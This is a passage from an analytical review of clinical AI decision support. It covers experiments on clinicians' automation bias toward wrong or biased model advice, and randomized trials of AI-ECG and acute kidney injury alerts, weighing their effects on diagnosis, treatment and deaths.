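If a clinician would call the police in 40 percent of cases when the model suggests medical help, an odds ratio of 2.82 means they would call the police in about 65 percent of cases when it suggests the police. The confidence intervals for the biased model's recommendations and flags do not overlap, so there is good evidence that clinicians followed the recommendations more than the flags. The evidence that flags removed the racial gap is weaker, because the odds ratios for the gap, 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, have widely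 overlapping intervals.

Clinicians also seemed to follow the unbiased model less when it only flagged a risk, although that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that replaces recommendations with flags can therefore expect doctors to ignore more bad advice, and perhaps some good advice too.

The wording tested closely resembles "recommend ICU admission", since calling the police is a response to a risk of violence roughly as requesting an ICU bed is a response to a risk of death. Clinical training also gave no clear protection. However, the participants chose alone between two options and could not learn more about the man, whereas a ward doctor can examine the patient and usually has to persuade an ICU doctor.

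Participants in the recommendation groups received an instruction on every call, either to send medical help or to call the police, while those in the flag groups saw nothing unless the model flagged the call. Part of the stronger effect of recommendations may come from that constant instruction. Hospitals don't give an equivalent one, such as "do not admit to the ICU", on reports without an alarm.

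A hospital can reasonably expect "recommend ICU admission" to produce more ICU requests than "high risk of death" for the same patients, but it can't use the experiment to estimate how many more.

### Whether explanations protect clinicians

A common response to automation bias is to show doctors the model's reasons. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. The idea is that doctors who can see bad reasoning will reject the advice based on it.

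*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states respond to AI predictions. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause. They judged two cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

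One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that, to the researchers' surprise, the fault was not obvious to participants.

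| Advice | Change in accuracy from the 73.0 percent baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the lost points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI at all. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning more false positives, the kind of mistake that false alarms encourage.

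A heatmap is arguably a poor explanation, because it shows which areas most influenced the model's output but leaves the doctor to work out why they matter. A written reason, such as a potassium result or a passage from a guideline, would be easier to check against the record. Another limitation is that the participants were answering a web survey.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built and tested CORA, a system that retrieves passages from medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to answer questions with citations to them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

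Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source among the citations, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent when they found none. Doctors therefore had good reason to trust well-supported answers more.

But sometimes a wrong answer looked well supported. Among physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when they thought no source supported CORA's. When they thought a source did support it, only 8 of 23 kept their own. The other 15 gave up a correct answer even though they had read and judged the evidence, as advocates of explained advice ask.

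The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize how convincing the citations looked. Questions on which a wrong answer seems well supported may simply be harder. The study still makes it hard to argue that advice becomes safe once the doctor can review the reasons for it. The source also has to support the conclusion, and a busy reader may not notice when it doesn't.

### Deliberately wrong advice from language models

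CORA's mistakes arose naturally, but other researchers have inserted errors into a language model's advice, which makes the effect easier to measure. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

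The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18 points.

Those figures average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in reasoning score on those cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

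The course did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show that partly wrong advice is worse than none.

Experience somewhat protects clinicians from wrong machine advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

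| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions could miss this effect of experience. The effect matters for alarms because the first doctor to see one at night is often junior.

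These experiments probably overstate how readily doctors would follow an alarm that is usually false. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas a ward doctor whose last ten alarms were mostly wrong has reason to distrust the next one. The findings apply best to software that is right most of the time and occasionally badly wrong.

The total harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2 percent. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 32 observations. These results are reassuring about this model, but hospitals can't assume the same of ECG programs with error rates of 30 or 40 percent.

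There is some evidence that doctors copy advice less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which the researchers take as evidence against direct copying. This result is much weaker evidence about errors, because a physician could follow a rare piece of bad advice without changing the general character of the notes.

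### Correct advice that doctors ignore

Doctors also reject machine advice when it is right. In 171 of the decisions that Chanda and colleagues recorded, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The physicians did not switch to the right answer in 61 of these (36 percent). When they saw no supporting citation, they did not follow the correct advice in 33 of 50 decisions.

In the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model barely raised physicians' scores. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Most of the potential benefit did not reach the physicians' answers. Some physicians may have rejected good advice. Others may never have received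 it, because they had to write their own questions to the model and may have written them badly.

That second explanation doesn't apply to alarm text, which arrives without a question, but the first does.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried to make physicians more skeptical in particular cases, because general skepticism would probably lead them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. The study gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

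The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This preprint result is promising, but the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. The method also relies on the other models to catch the mistake. If they all make the same error, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice, which could be worse than seeing no light.

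### Own judgment first, advice second

A simple safeguard is to have doctors commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each case before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and could revise their answer.

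Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85 percent. Those who saw it second scored 75 percent before seeing it and 82 percent afterward. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This result may not justify showing the advice first with other models, because the AI was good at these cases and scored 87 percent alone. An order that makes physicians rely more on the model will raise their scores whenever the model is better than they are. Everett and colleagues, who describe their trial as exploratory, did not insert wrong advice, and they suspect that early advice is more persuasive. If so, showing the advice first could do more damage with a model that is often wrong.

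Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still change a right answer to a wrong one. Physicians in the CORA study always answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers. In Everett's trial, in the group that saw the AI second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order can affect the software too. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that when the AI worked first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3 percent of the time. This rose to 48 percent when it received the physician's answers first, although the researchers had told it to disregard them. A doctor may then think a second opinion has confirmed the diagnosis, when the software has partly repeated it. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness because it used antibiotic orders. An AI-ECG that analyzes only the recording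 avoids this problem.

Alarms make the safeguard harder to apply, because the doctor may have no reason to form an opinion about the patient until the alarm sounds. But the doctor could learn that the 71-year-old's ECG needs attention, examine the patient, and write down a plan before seeing the words "Recommend ICU admission". None of these experiments tested that sequence.

### What a signature shows

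Hospitals often treat a doctor's signature as proof that someone has reviewed the machine's advice. In the experiments with wrong advice, a qualified person also gave the final answer and would presumably have signed it. Hospitals can't tell from a signature whether the person who accepted the decision would have made the same one without the advice.

A clinician's correct reading of a test is limited evidence that wrong machine text did not affect their recommendation. The residents who saw the wrong ECG text read the ECG much as their colleagues did, but recommended the invasive procedure three times as often. A hospital that asked them only to confirm the ECG reading would have missed this difference.

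High agreement between doctors and software is also ambiguous, since the software could be accurate or nobody could be checking it. The number of false alarms helps distinguish these explanations. If 26 of every 100 alarms are correct, as in the earlier calculation for low ejection fraction at 5 percent prevalence, a doctor who approves 90 of the 100 must have approved at least 64 false ones.

A short assessment that the doctor records before opening the recommendation would be better evidence of independent judgment. If the plan changes afterward, a reviewer could see what the doctor first thought and when the change happened. The reviewer could then ask whether new information about the patient justified the change or whether the machine's advice was the only new information.

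## Randomized trials of alarms that lead to intensive care or a specialist consultation

Unlike those experiments, randomized trials on hospital wards involve real patients. Researchers randomly assign which patients' doctors receive an alarm, then compare deaths, diagnoses and treatments in the two groups. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference between them probably comes from the alarm. Patients whose doctors ignored the message still count in the alarm group. The result therefore depends on the accuracy of the software, the doctor's response and the value of whatever treatment followed. When an alarm fails to help, it can be hard to tell which of these was the problem.

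### A message that predicts death

In the Taiwanese trial introduced earlier, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, software sent the attending physician a smartphone message whenever a patient's predicted risk of death passed the 95th percentile. About one in ten patients passed this threshold. The message contained a request for intensive attention but did not name a disease or treatment. Doctors of control patients with equally high predicted risk received no message.

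Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people in two groups die over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The data are therefore compatible with a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. At face value, the alert prevented one death for about every 143 patients in its group.

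Most of the benefit appeared among the flagged patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Lin and colleagues planned this analysis in advance, so it is more trustworthy than a subgroup analysis chosen afterward. A real effect should appear among the flagged patients, because doctors received no warning about the others.

If the whole 0.7-point gain came from the one patient in ten whom the software flagged, deaths in that group fell by about 7 percentage points. The hazard ratio gives a similar estimate: about 23 percent of flagged control patients died, and a ratio of 0.69 would lower that to about 16.5 percent. Either estimate would be a very large benefit for a text message, with roughly one fewer death for every 15 flagged patients.

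Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than flagged control patients, and fewer of them died of heart disease (0.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent). This 2.2-point difference accounts for roughly a third of the reduction in deaths from all causes, which was about 7 points. The alert may have prevented some cardiac deaths by getting patients with failing hearts into the ICU in time, but if the alert did reduce mortality, most of the patients it saved would otherwise have died of something else.

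The cardiac figure is also fragile because it rests on few deaths. If each group had about 800 flagged patients, 2.4 percent is 19 deaths and 0.2 percent is one or two. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. Older patients often die with several illnesses, so a reviewer who attributed a few deaths to infection instead of the heart could change this result considerably.

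Earlier treatment of sepsis is a more plausible explanation for some of the remaining gain. In the control group, a high score was strongly associated with later death from sepsis, which a doctor at the bedside can sometimes catch and treat early. Among the higher-risk patients, the score also tended to rise with heart rate and with the Modified Early Warning Score, a tally of abnormal vital signs. The software may partly have picked out patients who already looked unwell on the ward chart, and the message may have brought a doctor to them sooner. This explanation is speculative, and Lin and colleagues write that the precise mechanism is still unclear.

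The result is therefore weak evidence that ICU admission itself helps. The trial randomized only who got the message. Doctors then decided who got more intensive care, and they may also have examined patients, changed drugs or ordered tests, so the benefit could have come from any of these.

The National Defense Medical Center in Taiwan has licensed the algorithm to Quanta Computer, a computer manufacturer. The center will not profit from the algorithm's use in Taiwan's military hospitals, but 13 of the trial's authors may benefit financially from its use elsewhere. They include both people who designed the study and all five who reviewed the medical records. This financial interest matters little for the main result, because deaths are difficult to miscount, but it matters more for the cause of death, which requires judgment.

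An independent repeat of the trial would settle much of this, but there is no sign of one yet. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of studies up to 31 May 2026, found only one randomized trial with mortality as its main outcome. Judging by its description, that is the Taiwanese trial. The review excluded surgical wards and closed ICUs, so it could have missed a trial there. Outsiders would also struggle to test the same model because, although the training code is public, the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) are proprietary.

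One trial with an upper confidence limit of 0.99 is too little evidence for a hospital to assume that the same message would prevent one death for every 15 alerts on its own wards, but it is a good reason to run another trial.

### Alerts for a weak heart

Another alert from Taiwan flags a specific condition, a low ejection fraction. It uses the model from the accuracy section's discussion of false alarms. Tsai and colleagues tested the alert on 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. When the model classified a patient as high-risk, the hospital's record system showed an alert on the doctor's screen. The doctor could order an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart that measures ejection fraction), call a cardiologist or do nothing.

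The software flagged 629 patients in the alert group and 583 in the control group, whose doctors saw no alert.

| Flagged patients | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Had a cardiology consultation | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| Had an echocardiogram | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Low ejection fraction among those scanned | 34.2% | 20.2% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 30 days | 13.0% | 8.9% |

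The consultation rate rose by about 6 percentage points, or one extra consultation for roughly every 17 flagged patients. New diagnoses rose by about 4 percentage points, or one extra diagnosis for every 24 flagged patients. Every 1,000 inpatients with an ECG would produce about 92 alerts, five extra consultations and four extra diagnoses. A cardiology department could probably handle this workload, and the yield is good by the standards of screening.

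Surprisingly, doctors who saw the alert found more weak hearts with fewer scans. Tsai and colleagues suggest that doctors without the AI ordered scans as a precaution, while those with it chose more carefully whom to scan. But every patient in the table had the same flag, so doctors couldn't have used the flag alone to choose among them. They may have examined flagged patients more closely before choosing, and some asked a cardiologist. Chance may also have contributed.

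Consultations explain only some of the extra diagnoses. Among flagged patients who saw a cardiologist, scans found 36 cases with the alert and 17 without it. Among those who did not see one, the figures were 43 and 33. After adjusting for group size, about 30 percent of the gain was in patients who had not seen a cardiologist. Tsai and colleagues decided to analyze consultations only after looking at the data, and they describe the finding as a hypothesis for later trials.

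The main outcome also changed. The original registration specified an ejection fraction of 35 percent or less within 90 days, in 84,000 patients at several centers. The published trial used 50 percent or less within 30 days at a single center, and the researchers updated the registry in October 2024, about 17 months after the last patients enrolled. They disclose and explain the changes, but it's uncertain whether the alert would have passed the original test. It did not significantly increase diagnoses of the most severe cases, those with an ejection fraction of 30 percent or less, most of which doctors presumably find without it.

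Within 30 days, 4.3 percent of patients in the alert group and 4.5 percent of those in the group without it had died (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). This is only weak evidence against the alert, because drugs for a weak heart protect patients over months and years, and the alert added only four diagnoses per 1,000 patients. A much larger and longer trial would be needed to test whether the extra diagnoses help patients live longer.

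The trial also included only attending physicians who consented to take part, so hospitals that switch on the alert for all physicians may see a weaker response.

Primary care doctors responded to a similar alert mainly by ordering scans. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a trial by Yao and colleagues with 22,641 patients at 45 US practices. Among flagged patients, 49.6 percent had an echocardiogram with the alert and 38.1 percent without it. With the alert, 19.5 percent of flagged patients received a new diagnosis, compared with 14.5 percent without it, or one more for every 20 flagged patients. Another trial, in Nigeria, screened pregnant women and new mothers with an AI-equipped stethoscope and ECG. The screening found weak hearts in 4.1 percent, compared with 2.0 percent under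 standard care.

The increase in diagnoses is thus fairly consistent across hospitals, clinics and countries, which can't be said of the mortality result. It is also easier to achieve, since doctors who look harder for a common hidden condition will normally find more cases.

### An alert for heart attacks

Speed matters most in heart attacks where a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. Doctors usually reopen the artery with a small balloon, and hospitals measure the "door-to-balloon time" from the patient's arrival to the artery's reopening. A third Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, tested AI-ECG alerts for these heart attacks. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues report that the median door-to-balloon time for emergency department patients was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them.

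Saving fourteen minutes is worthwhile because heart muscle continues to die while the artery is blocked. The alert also speeds up a process the hospital already knows how to carry out, since the treatment is clear once a doctor confirms the heart attack.

The burden on staff depends on how often the alarm is false and what it triggers. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 emergency patients have this kind of heart attack and the software correctly clears 99 percent of the others. It would produce about ten false alarms, two for every patient who needs the procedure. The burden is trivial if each alarm only makes a cardiologist look at the ECG, but if it calls in a whole procedure team at night, the hospital would want to know how many of those calls were false as well as how many minutes the alarm saved.

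### Kidney alarms as a test of harm

Software can easily detect acute kidney injury (AKI) by comparing blood creatinine results, but doctors have no specific treatment for it. Doctors often overlook AKI, and fewer than half of the patients who have it get the diagnosis in their records. Alerts therefore seemed like an obvious improvement, and many US hospitals and the UK's National Health Service introduced them before there was good evidence that they helped patients.

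Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomized 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury (AKI) at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. A pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's chart, whether an intern, an attending physician or a nurse practitioner. It offered to add AKI to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of suggested tests. Anyone who responded by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours.

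The pop-up alert changed care slightly, but outcomes were similar in both groups. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent of patients in the alert group and 34.8 percent in the usual-care group, and requested kidney consultations about equally often for both. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the alert group and 20.9 percent of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis (filtering of the blood by machine) or developed a more severe stage of acute kidney injury.

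In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, more patients died with alerts than without them.

| Deaths within 14 days | With alert | Without alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching hospitals | Not shown | Not shown | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

If the alert caused the difference, it led to one extra death for about every 14 patients in those two hospitals. That harm is about as large as the benefit among flagged patients in the Taiwanese mortality trial.

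There are good reasons to doubt that the alert was the cause. The two hospitals had only 765 patients and 92 deaths between them. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. In the Taiwanese trial, the subgroup was planned and the overall result was also favorable. Still, chance would rarely produce such a large gap between the two kinds of hospital (P = 0.001), so it would be reckless to ignore it.

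Nobody has found a convincing explanation for the extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals. Wilson told Medical Xpress (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021) that doctors might be giving too much intravenous fluid or getting distracted, but that there was no clear cause. Across all six hospitals, the alert raised the share of patients with fluid orders by only about 4 percentage points. Excess fluid is a plausible cause of harm because it can build up in the lungs when the kidneys are failing. But unless the rise was much larger at the non-teaching hospitals, fluid could not explain 7 extra deaths per 100 patients, even if everyone who received it because of the alert had died. Wilson and colleagues also found that the changes in care they measured did not appear to explain the worse outcomes.

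Distraction is harder to measure. The software generated 226,316 alerts during the trial, or about 38 per patient, including silent alerts recorded for the usual-care group. A typical patient's alerts reached seven different clinicians. A pop-up about creatinine may make a doctor forget why they opened the chart, but the trial offers no direct evidence that this happened.

The researchers left fluids out of the suggested orders because they wanted to include only low-risk tests and procedures, but doctors gave more fluid anyway. An alarm can therefore lead to treatment that its text doesn't suggest, so a committee that approves the text has not approved everything doctors may do in response.

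The trial's safeguards were also poorly suited to finding this problem. Two ethics boards waived patient consent because they considered the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare. An outside safety board checked the results four times during the trial but never looked at each hospital separately. A hospital that switches on an alert without a trial may not check deaths at all.

### More treatment without better outcomes

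One way to try to strengthen a kidney alert is to add treatment advice. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested this at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, China. Their system sent a message to clinicians' phones with the patient's bed number and creatinine result, and the telephone number of the kidney consultation service. The message advised them to improve the patient's circulation, stop unnecessary drugs that damage the kidneys, adjust antibiotic doses and use dialysis "if necessary". Clinicians received no more than three messages about each patient.

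They certainly responded. The analysis covered 2,208 patients who developed AKI in the hospital.

| Care or outcome | With message | Without message |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within 2 days | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Urine test within 2 days | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers within 3 days | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| AKI recorded at discharge | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 18.8% | 15.9% |
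| Death in hospital | 19.9% | 17.7% |

Several of these changes were what a kidney specialist would want, such as the drop in painkillers that can harm the kidneys. But kidney function over the next week was no better. The differences in dialysis and deaths could be due to chance, but neither favored the message.

In the surgical ICU, the odds of dialysis were 1.54 times as high with the message as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.20), and 24.3 percent of patients had a kidney consultation, compared with 18.2 percent without the message. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra fluid may have created some of the need for dialysis. The message's mention of dialysis may also have contributed. They made this comparison after the fact, along with several others, so the result may be due to chance.

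The software was also less precise than planned. It randomized 4,536 patients but could not properly screen out those who did not meet the trial's criteria, so the researchers had to exclude more than half of the randomized patients from the analysis.

Other trials have had similar results. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial by Wilson, in which the system paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist. The pages did not change how they managed AKI or improve survival. In *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, a trial of 200 patients, an alert plus recommended care made no difference to kidney function, although doctors were more likely to stop blood-pressure drugs when a patient's pressure was low.

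The most promising result is from an alert about drugs that may harm the kidneys. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* included 5,060 patients with AKI who were taking at least one of three kinds of these drugs. Doctors stopped such a drug within 24 hours for 61.1 percent of patients with the alert and 55.9 percent without it. Death, dialysis or worsening AKI occurred in 23.1 percent of patients with the alert and 25.3 percent without it. The relative risk was 0.92, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.01, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

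Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies, six of them randomized, with 41,837 patients in total. The table converts their results into expected numbers per 1,000 patients with acute kidney injury (AKI).

| Per 1,000 patients | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of evidence |
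|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 167 | 161 | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) | Low |
| Dialysis | 59 | 68 | 1.16 (1.05 to 1.28) | Very low |
| Kidney consultations | 135 | 196 | 1.45 (1.04 to 2.02) | Very low |

For every 1,000 patients, alerts were associated with 61 more consultations and nine more patients on dialysis, without a clear reduction in deaths. Some of the extra dialysis may have been appropriate treatment that doctors would otherwise have missed. But if it was saving many lives, the first row should show a clearer reduction in deaths.

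The consultation figure needs particular caution because results varied widely between studies. In the US pop-up trial and the Nanjing trial, consultations rose little or not at all. Chen and colleagues also found that worsening AKI was slightly less common with alerts (relative risk 0.91), but results differed significantly between randomized and non-randomized studies. Li and colleagues had found the same split in earlier research, where seven of ten non-randomized studies reported better outcomes with kidney alerts and most randomized trials did not. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with training and extra staff, so a simple before-and-after comparison includes their effects in the alert's apparent benefit.

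### Sending a kidney specialist

When a ward doctor doesn't know what to do about an alarm, perhaps the hospital should send a specialist. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find patients at the University of Chicago's hospital who were at risk of acute kidney injury but did not yet have it. Research assistants watched the scores on a dashboard and asked eligible patients for consent. Of the 180 patients who took part, half received usual care. The other half were seen by a nephrologist (kidney specialist), who also wrote structured advice and spoke to the ward team, all within six hours.

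The trial found no sign that early consultations helped the kidneys, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. AKI developed in 42 percent of the patients who had them and 36 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Peak creatinine was the same in both groups. Among patients on ordinary wards, 37.5 percent of those who had an early consultation were back in a hospital within 90 days, compared with 63.2 percent of the others. That was one of many comparisons in a small group, so the difference may be chance.

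The ward teams fully followed only 48 percent of the specialists' recommendations after early consultations, and Churpek and colleagues think this may explain the failure. The share was similar in usual care, at 50 percent. The lower compliance that the researchers emphasize was limited to advice on drugs and fluids, which teams followed completely 41 percent of the time after early consultations and 68 percent of the time in usual care. The usual-care figures come from just seven patients who had a consultation, so the comparison is weak.

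The ward doctors may have had sensible reasons to hold back. Only 16 percent of the flagged patients went on to develop moderate or severe AKI, the problem the specialist was trying to prevent. Stopping a useful drug has drawbacks, and it is hard to persuade a busy team to accept them for a patient whose kidneys are still working.

*Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of expert advice for 4,003 patients who already had AKI at seven US hospitals. An alert went first to a "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist, who sent recommendations for the individual patient through the record system within an hour.

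Compliance rates often include actions that doctors would have taken anyway. The trial team could account for this because they wrote recommendations for every patient before randomization but gave them to the ward doctors for only half. Doctors carried out 33.8 percent of the recommendations they received and 24.3 percent of those they never saw. The advice therefore changed fewer than one recommended action in ten, or about one action for every three patients.

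Outcomes hardly differed, which isn't surprising given how little care changed. Death, dialysis or worsening AKI occurred in 19.8 percent of patients whose doctors received the advice and 18.4 percent of the others (difference 1.4 points, 95% confidence interval −1.1 to 3.8). Aklilu and colleagues tested whether sending expert notes helps patients, so their trial provides much less evidence about whether the recommended treatments work.

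Churpek and colleagues point to BigpAK-2, an international trial of 1,180 surgical patients whose urine tests showed early signs of kidney stress. In the group assigned a set of protective measures, 47 percent of patients received all of them, compared with 5 percent under usual care. Moderate or severe acute kidney injury (AKI) developed in 14.4 percent of the assigned group and 22.3 percent of the usual-care group. The measures can therefore prevent some kidney injury, at least after major surgery, when someone makes sure patients get them. The 47 percent compliance rate was about as low as the rate in Chicago, but it was 42 percentage points higher than under usual care, compared with a difference of under 10 points in the kidney action team's trial.

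### ICU admission by policy

Low compliance does not explain every disappointing result. In the French trial of patients aged 75 and over described in the first section, the recommendation to admit came from a policy rather than software, and doctors followed it much more often than the American doctors followed the kidney advice. ICU admissions rose by 27 percentage points, but deaths at six months did not fall, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 4 percent.

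The policy also had safeguards that a printed line on an ECG report lacks, most importantly a bedside examination by an ICU doctor before anyone decided on admission. Even this careful recommendation did not improve survival, so an automatic one based on a single ECG would need strong evidence of benefit.

ICU care may have helped some of these patients and harmed others, with the effects canceling out. A patient with a treatable infection might benefit from a few days of close monitoring, while a frail patient near the end of life might go through invasive treatment without benefit. The policy moved both kinds of patient into the ICU. An alarm could in principle choose patients more precisely, but only by predicting who benefits from intensive care. The models in these trials instead predict who will die or who has a disease.

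### Wording, recipients and available treatment

The table compares the main trials by the wording of the alarm or advice, who received it and what they could do about it.

| Trial | Content of the alarm or advice | Who received it | Available treatment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ECG mortality alert | High risk of death, with a request for intensive attention | Attending physician | Depends on the cause, which the alert did not give | Fewer deaths |
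| AI-ECG low-ejection-fraction alert | High risk of a weak heart | Ward doctors outside cardiology | Drugs that work over months and years | More diagnoses, no change in 30-day deaths |
| AI-ECG heart-attack alert | Suspected heart attack | Hospital clinicians | Reopening the artery at once | Treatment 14 minutes faster |
| US kidney pop-up | AKI, with a link to suggested tests | Everyone who could write orders | No specific treatment | No benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
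| Chinese kidney message | AKI, with general advice | Clinicians, by phone | No specific treatment | More treatment, no better outcomes |
| Kidney action team | Advice for the individual patient | A physician and pharmacist, then the ward | No specific treatment | Little change in care or outcomes |
| Early kidney consultation | Specialist advice before AKI develops | The ward team, in person | Preventive measures | No benefit |
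| French ICU policy | Admit to the ICU | Emergency and ICU doctors | Intensive care, with uncertain benefit | More admissions, no fewer deaths |

Alarms did best where the next step was clear. A doctor who learns of a possible heart attack or weak heart can confirm it with a quick test and then start a proven treatment. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describe a similar case. After researchers notified clinicians about calcium in the heart's arteries that AI had found on old chest scans, doctors prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol, to 51.2 percent of these patients, compared with 6.9 percent under usual care. For acute kidney injury (AKI), doctors have mostly general measures, and Wilson and colleagues had warned that an alert might therefore lead to unnecessary or harmful treatment.

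This pattern partly reflects what the researchers measured. The heart alerts improved diagnosis, prescribing and speed, which are easier to change than survival. Researchers judged most of the kidney alerts on kidney function, dialysis and deaths. The Chinese message would have looked like a clear success if they had counted only new diagnoses.

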